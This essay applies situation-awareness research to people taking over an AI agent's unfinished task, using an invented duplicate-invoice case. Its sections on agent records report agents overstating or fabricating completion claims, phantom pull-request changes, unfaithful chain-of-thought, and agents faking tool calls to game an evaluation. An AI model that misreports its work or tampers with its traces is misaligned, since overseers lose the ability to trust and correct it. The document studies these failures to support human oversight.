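# Rebuilding situation awareness from logs and summaries when taking over an AI agent's task

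## Situation awareness and what changes when it comes from reading

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task by itself. It issues commands, reads the results and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Many of these tasks still end up with a person, because the agent stops to ask for permission, gets stuck, or finishes something that somebody else has to extend. The takeover is when another party, the successor, assumes responsibility for the unfinished task and the work that follows. The successor can be another AI agent, but is often a person who saw none of the run.

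That person starts from records. The trace records the run step by step, including the agent's messages, stated reasoning, commands and tool results. A diff lists the lines added, removed or changed in files. There is usually also a summary, a short prose account by the agent or another model. The live state is separate from these records. It is the current condition of the files, databases, accounts and running processes that the agent touched.

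Pilots, plant operators and drivers have faced a version of this problem for decades, because automation hands work back to them too. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, calls what they need at that moment situation awareness. It means knowing what is going on in a changing situation well enough to act in it. American fighter crews reportedly used the phrase long before psychologists did. Researchers have mostly measured situation awareness in people watching a live scene. Someone taking over an agent's task reads a trace instead, so it is not obvious how much of the research applies.

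### The three levels

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied fighter cockpits, wrote the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, repeats it and explains its parts. Under this definition, a person with situation awareness perceives the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects their status into the near future. Endsley treats these as three levels.

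At Level 1, a driver on a motorway perceives the relevant facts, such as a lorry ahead with its brake lights on and a car in the mirror. At Level 2, the driver understands what these facts mean for the goal of passing the lorry safely: the gap to it is closing, and the car in the mirror is in the lane needed to pass. At Level 3, the driver projects that in a few seconds there will be no room to pull out, so it is time to brake.

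The person's goal determines what counts as an "element." For example, a driver needs to see the road signs when planning to leave at the next exit, and the fuel gauge when running low on fuel. So nobody can list the Level 1 facts for a task without first stating its purpose.

Experience matters most at Level 2. Endsley and Jones note that a novice may perceive as much as an expert but understand far less of it. They attribute the gap to the expert's mental model, an internal picture of how a system behaves, built through practice, that directs attention to what matters and supplies reasonable defaults where information is missing. They cite the air war over Vietnam, where most pilot losses came within the first ten missions, which they interpret as the period before pilots had built the mental models that combat requires. But pilots on their fiftieth mission differ from those on their fifth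 in other ways too, partly because only survivors fly that many, so the figure illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it.

A person without a good mental model has to work out the situation piece by piece in working memory, the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on acquiring and interpreting information. These limits matter in a takeover because the successor may never have worked on the system, and a long trace fills working memory quickly.

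### An agent and some duplicate invoices

Suppose a company's customers have been receiving duplicate invoices, and someone tells an agent to stop the duplicates. The agent reads the billing code and finds a plausible cause. When the billing program sends a request and gets no answer within a set time (the timeout), it sends the request again. If the first request went through and only the answer was late, the customer gets two invoices. The agent concludes that this retry code is the cause, edits three files, and reports that all tests pass. Then it asks a person to approve a longer timeout so that the program will repeat fewer requests.

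Customers get duplicate invoices because a second copy of the billing job is still running on an old server, not because of the retry code. The agent never looked at that server.

At Level 1, the person who takes over needs to know that three files have changed, the tests passed, the timeout has not changed yet because the agent is waiting for approval, and two copies of the billing job are running. The agent's message covers everything except the second copy.

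Level 2 is understanding what those facts mean for the goal, which is one invoice per customer. Passing tests mean that the code does what the tests check. Neither they nor the timeout have any bearing on a job on another machine. But a person who knows only about the files and the tests will probably, and understandably, take the result as good news.

At Level 3, that person wrongly expects the duplicates to stop, because the fact missing at Level 1 led to errors at both higher levels. The next billing run will produce duplicates again whether or not anyone approves the timeout. Approving it would also make the program wait longer before repeating requests that really did fail.

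The agent's question makes this harder to notice, because an engineer can sensibly answer whether a longer timeout is acceptable while knowing nothing about why customers get two invoices. The agent's message frames the situation by giving an account of what the problem is, which causes and options matter, and what the person has to decide. Endsley and Jones, drawing on research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman among others, argue that the way a problem is presented affects how people put the facts together and which mental model they use to solve it. One way this can go wrong is anchoring, in which people stay too close to a first explanation when later evidence should move their judgement further.

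Endsley and Jones describe a chain in which information can be lost at every link. A technical system picks up some of what is in the world, the display shows some of that, and the person absorbs some of what is on the display. In the invoice case, information about the second copy was lost at the first link. The world included the old server, but the agent's commands covered only the code and its tests. The trace holds the results of those commands, the summary is a selection from the trace, and the person takes in part of the summary, so neither a better trace viewer nor a more careful summary would have revealed the second copy.

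Endsley and Jones insist that situation awareness exists only in the mind of a person who has taken the information in, so the records in the same chain should not be mistaken for it. For example, a company can store every command an agent ran and still have no employee who knows what its billing system is doing.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have to take a task back from automation tend to do it badly. They are slower to detect that something has gone wrong, and they need extra time to understand the situation before they can diagnose the problem. This difficulty is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Some of it may come from loss of skill, as with a pilot who rarely flies by hand, but Endsley and Jones hold that loss of situation awareness is also a critical part.

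They cite an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The experimenters varied how much control people kept across five levels: the person decided everything alone, the system offered advice, the system acted once the person agreed, the system acted unless the person objected, or the system decided everything. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions alone.

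Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Participants who had left the decisions to the automation still knew the low-level facts (Level 1), but their comprehension (Level 2) suffered. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies this finding to cars, where a driver who only monitors processes information passively and may know the particulars but understand changes in the situation poorly. Endsley and Kiris thought this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss, but their explanation is an inference and is less certain than the loss itself.

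Participants in the navigation task had the facts but lacked the understanding that comes from having to use them to make a decision. If the result carries over to agents, the obvious remedy of giving fuller logs and a longer diff to a person who did not watch a run may not provide that understanding.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people work on a simulated control task with four components: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each component to the person, the computer or both. While the automation worked, people's performance benefited most from having the computer carry out the selected option. When the automation failed, people who had been removed from that step recovered worse. But awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the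 computer selected the option. The effect of automation on awareness therefore depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. The invoice agent took over nearly all of it: it looked for the cause, chose an explanation and edited the files, leaving the person a single approval.

Endsley nevertheless describes a conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As systems become more autonomous and reliable, their operators generally become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. With AI agents, a person who has approved forty sound changes might therefore be poorly prepared to judge the next one. None of the experiments described so far tested this directly.

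Taking back manual control can also reduce situation awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a study by Hainley and colleagues in which thirteen people flew a simulated lunar lander through changes of automation mode. Workload rose and awareness fell with the number of control loops a pilot had to close by hand after a change. During busy periods, pilots stopped attending to fuel, altitude and terrain. Someone who starts repairing the retry code halfway through reading the trace may lose awareness in the same way, though a lunar lander simulation with thirteen people is weak evidence for this.

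A larger difference between these experiments and a takeover from an agent is that the participants were present during the task. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* adopts terms from Natasha Merat and colleagues, who call a driver "in" the loop if they both control the car and monitor the driving, "on" the loop if they only monitor, and "out" of the loop if they do neither. Endsley and Kiris's participants sat in front of the task while the expert system handled it. Someone who opens an agent's trace the next morning was out of the loop for the entire run. They must build awareness from nothing rather than refresh what has faded, which may well be harder. But a person who knows they saw none of the run has less reason to think they already understand it.

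### Measuring awareness by freezing the task

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about a situation. Asking them how aware they feel is not much use, because someone who has missed a fact does not know that they missed it. In SAGAT, a person performs the task in a simulator. At an unpredictable moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation at that moment. A driver might be asked where the nearest car is (Level 1), whether the gap in the next lane is big enough (Level 2) and which car will reach the junction first (Level 3).

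In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reports two studies of the technique's validity and intrusiveness, and concludes that the freezes do not disturb normal behaviour. Researchers still look for alternatives because real motorway traffic cannot be frozen. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) is part of a line of work that tries to estimate awareness during the task without questioning the operator. In the lunar-lander study, the experimenters tracked changes in awareness through the pilots' spoken callouts of altitude, fuel and terrain hazards, which served as tertiary tasks.

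In a version for readers, someone would read the trace, the diff and the summary from the invoice case, then close everything and answer three questions: which programs can currently issue an invoice, whether the passing tests have any bearing on the duplicates, and what will happen at the next billing run. Adapting the method to readers creates two problems.

SAGAT partly tests memory because it blanks the screen. That is reasonable for a driver, who has no time to look things up. A reader can reopen the trace, so forgetting the name of an edited file does little harm, and knowing where to find it may be enough.

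A bigger difficulty is establishing the correct answers. A simulator stores the true state of its world, and in a staged takeover the experimenter planted the second billing job and can mark the answers accordingly. In a real takeover, nobody has a list of correct answers. Whoever writes the questions is likely to draw them from the records, so the quiz would measure only knowledge of those records. A person could answer every question correctly (which files changed, how many tests ran, what the agent proposed) and still be wrong about the invoices.

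### What a reader has instead of a scene

A driver who looks up sees the road as it is now, but someone reading the logs sees the billing system as it was when the agent last ran a command on it. "All tests pass" may have been true at 4:10 p.m., but since then a colleague may have merged another change, or the old server may have sent another batch. The person taking over needs to understand both the situation during the run and the present one, and the records cover only the first. Endsley's definition requires projection into the near future, which has to start from the present. So until somebody compares the records with the live state, reading them can at best give awareness of a situation that has ended.

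The agent has also selected the evidence. A trace holds the results of the commands that the agent chose to run with a theory of the problem in mind, whereas a windscreen shows whatever is in front of the car, including things that nobody thought to look for. Once the agent suspected the retry code, it had every reason to open retry files and no particular reason to list the jobs on an old server. The trace also contains the agent's own comments, which deserve less trust than a tool's raw output but appear side by side with it.

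Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, apply the three levels to AI agents and emphasize this problem. Agents produce fluent explanations, summaries and plans, and a coherent account can hide weak evidence. They add that an agent may change over time, because its makers update the model, change its instructions or extend its tools. Someone who learned over a few months that an agent's summaries were dependable may be relying on the track record of what is, in effect, a different agent. Their most useful warning for a takeover is that a person and an agent can share an understanding even though the person has lost any real oversight. In the invoice case, for example, the two might agree entirely about the retry code. The paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, so it identifies a risk without measuring how often it occurs.

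A trace lists the agent's actions in the order they happened: a search, a file, a failed command, another file, an edit, a test run. Endsley and Jones recommend nearly the opposite for displays. They want information grouped by the person's goals and already worked up to the level at which the person will use it. For example, a pilot should see how much time and distance the remaining fuel allows, and should not have to calculate them from fuel, speed and altitude. The equivalent in the invoice case would be a list of everything that can issue an invoice, with its current condition. Someone reading the trace has to compile that list from the individual actions.

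People like summaries because they don't have to piece the details together themselves, but whoever writes the summary has already decided what matters. Endsley and Jones favour cutting extraneous material but warn against designs that automatically filter information by the current goal, because people need an overview to notice when another goal has become more important. An agent that has misdiagnosed the problem cannot easily tell which details are extraneous and which are essential. Putting the summary at the top of a trace creates another problem, because it then acts as a kind of briefing. Endsley and Jones observe that briefings before combat missions create strong expectations, and that crews process information faster when it agrees with those expectations and make more errors when it does not.

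The reader does have one large advantage, which is time. In one driving-simulator experiment, the car signaled drivers to take back control either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. They could take over within a couple of seconds in both conditions. With five seconds' warning, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. With seven, they spent part of the extra time deciding what to do. Drivers had their hands on the wheel well before they knew what was around the car. A person reading a trace seldom has so little time. They can stop, go back, run a query or call someone in finance.

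They may not use the time well. Rereading the trace for an hour teaches them nothing new about the old server, and people stop looking when they feel they know enough. Endsley and Jones, following a scheme by Christ, McKeever and Huff, consider both how good a person's awareness is and how confident the person is in it. Someone with good awareness and little confidence hesitates to act. Someone who realises their awareness is poor will hold back and gather more information, which often saves them from a mistake. The dangerous combination is poor awareness with high confidence. "All tests pass" is very likely to produce it, because the statement is true and sounds final but is unrelated to why customers are getting two invoices.

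### Is it an explanation or a label?

Some researchers think the concept of situation awareness is a mistake. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, an everyday notion presented as science. They said that folk models replace one label with another instead of explaining behaviour by breaking it into parts, that they stretch to cover almost any case, and that no observation could show them to be false. John Flach had already raised the suspicion in the 1990s that the concept is circular. An investigator might explain a pilot's wrong response as a loss of situation awareness when the only evidence of that loss is the wrong response.

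The complaint is a strong one. Suppose the person in the invoice case approves the timeout, the duplicates continue, and reviewers conclude that the person "lacked situation awareness". That conclusion adds nothing to what everybody already knew, and it shifts attention to the person and away from the old server, the agent's search and the wording of the request.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They regard awareness as a diagnosis of the state of the world, which is distinct from the choice a person then makes and can be scored against the truth. They also hold that measures of awareness are falsifiable, because researchers can test whether they help predict performance. Endsley answered the critics at length in 2015 and attributed much of the dispute to misreading. For instance, the levels are not a fixed sequence, since a person who understands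 a situation can infer a fact they have not yet seen and look for it. Endsley also distinguishes awareness, a state of knowledge, from the processes by which people reach it.

The best answer to the charge of circularity, that awareness is just another name for doing well, is probably that awareness and performance do not always match when researchers measure them separately. Endsley and Jones report a study of simulated air combat in which better awareness went with better results only among pilots who had the technical and operational means to exploit it. In the same study, pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily do badly if they realised it and flew accordingly.

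The evidence that awareness measures predict performance is weaker. A later meta-analysis found a strong correlation between the two, but it included only positive, statistically significant correlations. Critics pointed out that this selection guaranteed a positive result, and they found a smaller average effect without this restriction. Awareness measures may still predict performance, but this analysis cannot show how well.

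The objection matters more for some uses of the concept than for others. *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2008), a separate review of Endsley's 1995 articles and their influence, found the concept used in training, error analysis and design, among other areas. Of these three, error analysis is the most open to the objection. Nobody froze the task to question the operator before the accident, so the analyst has to guess at the operator's awareness from the outcome, which is the circular reasoning that Flach described. A designer or trainer can specify in advance what a person ought to know and then test whether they know it.

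A modest use of the term "situation awareness" is enough for takeovers. It doesn't require believing that awareness is a thing inside the head that causes good decisions. Before approving anything, the successor (or whoever designs the handover) writes down what has to be known about the present state, what it means for the goal and what should happen next, in statements specific enough to turn out wrong. "The reviewer lost situation awareness" is too vague for this, but anyone with access to the servers can check "The reviewer believed that one billing job was running, and there were two" by listing the jobs.

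## The records an agent leaves and how far each can be trusted

Someone taking over the invoice task has five sources of information: the live state of the billing system, the diff of the three edited files, the results of the agent's commands, the reasoning it wrote between them, and its closing summary. The agent composed only the reasoning and the summary, but it also chose which files to edit and which commands to run. Even a record it could not have falsified may therefore be accurate without showing what the person taking over needs to know.

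### Live state

A system's live state is the result of everything that acts on it, including the agent, other employees, customers and scheduled jobs. It is more reliable than any other record for questions about the present. If the list of running processes contains two billing jobs, then two are running, even if the trace shows a different number.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. A single database query is enough to expose the false claim. Advani could score thousands of such conversations automatically because every test task specified how the database should look at the end. A successor rarely has such a specification, and a running billing job looks the same whether or not it should be running. Somebody therefore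 has to work out what the right state would be before using the live state to judge whether the goal has been met.

The live state also shows only what is there at the moment of checking, not how it got there. Finding the second job on the old server does not reveal who started it or whether a colleague keeps it there on purpose. A job that runs only at midnight will not appear in a list of processes at noon.

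People can also check the right system but the wrong version of it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) searched logs of real coding sessions for reports that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In one case, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but its output showed an older commit (a saved version of the code), because the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

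### The diff

Version-control software stores successive versions of files and computes a diff by comparing two of them. Because no language model is involved, a diff is about as trustworthy as a record can be for showing which lines changed.

A diff omits everything the agent considered and dropped. If the invoice agent had thought of making the database refuse a second invoice for the same order and decided against it, the diff of the three retry files would look the same. A diff also omits actions that change no tracked file, such as restarting a server, deleting database rows or emailing a customer.

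A diff also doesn't show where code should have changed but didn't. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user wanted the domain fields on a page to become dropdown menus. The agent changed one form, got a successful build and reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. In another, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page's own search code still requested 100 at a time, so the new default didn't apply. Both edits look right in isolation, and a reader can see what is missing only by knowing the rest of the program.

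*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses an invented case to argue that diffs hide an agent's reasons. A web application has a rule that all database access must go through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent adds a cache that queries the database directly. The code passes its tests and the site gets faster. According to the paper, the change looks harmless in a diff, but the agent's written plan shows that it bypassed the module deliberately, for speed. The diff does omit the rule and the motive, but it shows the direct query, so a reviewer who knew the rule could catch the violation. The example also depends on the agent having written down its real reasons.

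An agent can also push a correct diff to the wrong place. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the proposal it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so the proposal didn't include the work.

### Tool results

Tool results come from programs such as test suites, compilers, searches and database queries, so they do not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. But agents sometimes trim the output. In the sample that Yang and colleagues studied, one agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and then reported "All clean". The filtered output showed only that the program had run and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error.

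A passing test also shows only that the code works under the conditions the test set up. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In a database task, two tests confirmed that the tables had matching indexes, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a certain kind of key, and the tests did not establish what would happen to such a table.

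A log doesn't show what changed after it ended, and a test result may be out of date even within the same run if the agent edited the code after the test.

Even so, tool results are the best evidence of what an agent looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects, then used the tool results to determine which lines each agent had seen. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A successor can therefore use the trace to find the parts of a system that the agent hadn't seen enough of to judge, such as the old server in the invoice case.

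All of this assumes that the results are real. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their traces and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. That was an extreme case, but any agent that can write to the place where a trace is stored can alter the trace.

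### The agent's stated reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The language model generates this text the same way it generates the rest of its output. This text is often the only record of the agent's plan and the options it rejected. In the invoice trace, a reader might learn from it that the agent suspected the retry code almost from the start and never mentioned other machines.

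Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. A common test is to plant a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. Models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of the cases where they used it. Training that rewarded correct outcomes improved this at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

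Other methods and models give higher figures. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's evaluation of twelve open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes them as still far from perfect.

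Results from planted hints may not generalise well to longer tasks. A model can often answer a short question without any written reasoning, whereas diagnosing a billing fault takes many steps that build on each other. *One Faithful Pass* describes research in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when the problem was computationally heavy and when the model had been tuned for reasoning. The hint results may therefore make an agent's notes on a hard debugging step look less informative than they are.

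But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. The paper also reports cases in which the reasoning contains nothing false but leaves out important parts of the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) draws on a distinction between faithfulness and monitorability that covers such cases, since a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

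Reasoning can also look responsible to a reader who does not know what the model was told to do. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether older models stayed faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains on sources classed as opposing, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone reading only that reasoning would take it for care about accuracy. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. A successor reading an agent's reasoning therefore also needs the original instructions.

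More recent evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's report on the model's tests and risks), which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's investigators read the model's internal states during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. That figure includes awareness the model wrote down as well as awareness it didn't, so it does not measure how often the written reasoning left something out. cheema also complains that the card does not show how the awareness changed behaviour. Still, a model's choices can have influences that a reader of the trace would never see.

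The agent's stated reasoning is still useful. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports a test in which a monitor that could read the chain of thought caught all the sabotage. When the model stopped narrating, 9.2% of the sabotage went undetected. A successor can use stated reasoning to find leads, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the agent had no other reason for what it did.

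### Summaries and pull-request descriptions

An agent's summary may be a closing message, a report file or the description of a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase). It can supply the purpose of the work, which the diff lacks. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) surveyed 64 developers and found that they valued statements of purpose and explanations of code for preserving the rationale of a change. That research concerned descriptions by people, who usually know why they made a change, whereas an agent's statement of purpose is subject to the same doubts as its reasoning.

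Presentation is a poor guide to accuracy. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* and found that the agents described their changes in distinct styles. OpenAI Codex often used headings and lists, while Cursor wrote politely in plain text. Reviewers responded faster to more structured descriptions, possibly because the changes were simpler. The researchers did not check whether the descriptions were accurate.

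Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, came closer to doing so. They analysed 23,247 closed pull requests by the same five agents, all from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. To measure inconsistency, they computed a score for how closely each pull request's title and description matched its code changes. The score combined whether the types of file mentioned in the description, such as tests or documentation, were among those changed (40%), whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code (30%), and whether its wording suited the kind of task (30%). Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to choose a cut-off, and pull requests that scored below it were counted as highly inconsistent.

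By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also judged 432 pull requests to be partly or wholly misaligned and sorted them into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4%, was phantom changes, where the description claims changes that the agent did not make. Understated scope, where the description leaves out significant changes, made up 22.0%, and placeholder or incomplete text made up 18.8%.

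Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The highly inconsistent ones that they merged took a mean of 55.8 hours, about 3.5 times the 16.0 hours for the others. Both associations held after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. But the merge-time comparison includes only 115 highly inconsistent pull requests, 77 of them by Codex. Copilot's highly inconsistent pull requests were merged faster than its others, although this is based on just eight cases. Gong and colleagues overstate the gap when they call it roughly 40 wasted hours per pull request. Highly inconsistent pull requests drew fewer reviews and comments on average, so much of the extra time may have been waiting rather than work.

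The 1.7% suggests that gross mismatches are rare, so a description of test changes usually comes with a change to some test file. It is much less reassuring about subtler mismatches. On the hand-labelled sample, the score identified only 54.8% of the clearly misaligned pull requests, and the researchers counted partial mismatches as aligned. More importantly, they compared descriptions with diffs, not with what the code does. If the invoice agent had written "Fixes duplicate invoices by changing how the billing code retries requests", its description would match the diff well, but customers would still get two invoices.

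### How often agents misreport their work

The rate is far higher when researchers check individual claims against the whole record. Besides collecting challenged reports, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from logs of real coding sessions and compared each with the commands and results that preceded it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because the agent had run no test for it. The logs came from developers who had chosen to publish them, so the figure may not hold for work inside companies.

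Of the 339 challenged claims that could be classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported an action, number or check, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited real work or evidence to the wrong file, feature or version. A few claims fell into more than one group. The edits, tests and pushes were often real but established less than the agent claimed, so outright invention was not the typical problem.

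In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 coding sessions in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent. This is a share of the problems developers noticed, not of all agent reports, so it leaves out false claims that developers believed. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the episodes became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. The evidence for that rise is weak, because it was not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions when the two were analysed separately.

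Tests with a known right answer can expose false claims of success without relying on somebody to notice them. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from several older models. The agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. They did so in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways, so the independent check may not account for the whole gap. Because the agents completed most tasks, false claims of success made up about 6% of all conversations. In a separate set of personal-app tasks, when agents recorded an explicit status for a failed task, they marked it as a success 75.8% of the time.

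Smyth and colleagues gave agents the feasible but tedious task of reviewing every file in a collection that fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything. Reviews with this false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews in which the agent opened every file. The researchers designed the collections to make thorough review difficult, so the rates are probably higher than on routine jobs.

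Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents and then summarise what the subagents report. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, the models covered more files but still reported full coverage in 50.3% of the reviews they left incomplete.

Agents are much more candid under other conditions. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, toy programming tasks whose tests could not all pass. The researchers reran the original tests themselves and recorded every change to the files. The model did not hide a failure in any of the 36 runs. When the prompt told it to speak up if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all twelve runs. Without that instruction, it submitted the work as done in four of twelve runs but still disclosed the failure in its report.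 This is thin evidence about long tasks, because the study used only one small model and the contradictions were so obvious.

Results for a single model also vary widely with the test. According to Digital Applied's account of the Anthropic (2026) system card, the Fable 5 generation had a dishonesty rate of 4.6% on a test of code summaries, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. So even if a developer's low figure for one kind of summary is accurate, a successor may learn little from it about the report in front of them.

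### Omission, error and deliberate misstatement

A report can mislead by leaving something out, by getting something wrong, or by stating something the agent had reason to know was false. A successor needs to respond differently to each.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find by reading the report, because there is no false sentence to check. In the file reviews, 27.5% of the incomplete runs ended with a report that neither claimed full coverage nor mentioned the gap. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews and made an explicit false claim in 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 had no such omissions, but it falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the other 41%. To find omissions, a successor has to start from a list of what the task required and look for each item in the tool results.

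An error leaves a specific claim that someone can test. One agent in the Yang sample created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent recounted and found ten. Reporting a guess as fact is a more consequential error. In an audio task, an assistant process suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated that the component carried no audio and caused the silence, although no test had isolated it. The invoice agent did much the same with the retry code.

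A false statement alone doesn't show that an agent deliberately misstated its work; that takes evidence about what the model was doing. "I reviewed every file" reads the same whether the agent lost track of its work or knowingly exaggerated. Smyth and colleagues don't judge intent and check only whether the agent's transcript contradicts the claim. They suggest that training may have rewarded the appearance of completion, which could produce false reports without intent to deceive. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model and responded by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews.

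The fake tool calls in the Hugging Face incident are stronger evidence of intent, because the agents were testing ways to mislead whoever inspected the trace. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows some system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. So a false statement in a report may come from a person's instructions. A successor who suspects deliberate misstatement needs the live state or a log the agent could not edit, because rereading the trace is not enough.

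### The records and the three levels

The table sets each record against Endsley's levels, for a reader who has nothing else to go on.

| Record | Level 1: the facts | Level 2: what they mean for the goal | Level 3: what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live state | Strong for the present, wherever someone looks | Only if the reader knows what the state should be | The necessary starting point, but not a forecast |
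| Diff | Strong for changes to tracked files | Partial, for a reader who knows the code | Partial, if the changed code is what will run |
| Tool results | Strong for what a command returned at the time | Limited to the conditions the command covered | Weak once anything has changed |
| Stated reasoning | Leads to check | The agent's interpretation, perhaps incomplete | The agent's plans and expectations |
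| Summary or pull-request description | Claims to check | The agent's account of the purpose and result | The next steps the agent chose to mention |

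## Finding out what was done and what state things are in

A person who takes over an agent's task reaches Level 1 mostly by reading, and has to read with specific questions in mind. Six questions, based on Endsley's definition and on what each record can hold, cover most takeovers, though no experiment has established the exact list.

| Question | Where to look | Answer in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
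| What was the original request? | The first message to the agent, or the person who sent it | Stop customers from getting duplicate invoices |
| What did the agent change? | The diff for files, tool results for everything else | Three files of retry code; the timeout is still the same |
| Which commands failed? | Errors in the tool results, and what the agent did next | None |
| Which checks ran, and when? | Tool results after the last edit | The tests, which passed; no check counted invoices per customer |
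| What is running now? | The live state of every machine that can send an invoice | Two billing jobs, one of them on an old server |
| What have other people changed since? | Version history, deployment records, colleagues | Perhaps a colleague's change, merged after the 4:10 p.m. test run |

The original request comes first because the goal determines which other facts matter. Someone who starts from the invoice agent's last message will look up timeout settings, but someone who starts from the request will ask what can send an invoice, which leads to the old server.

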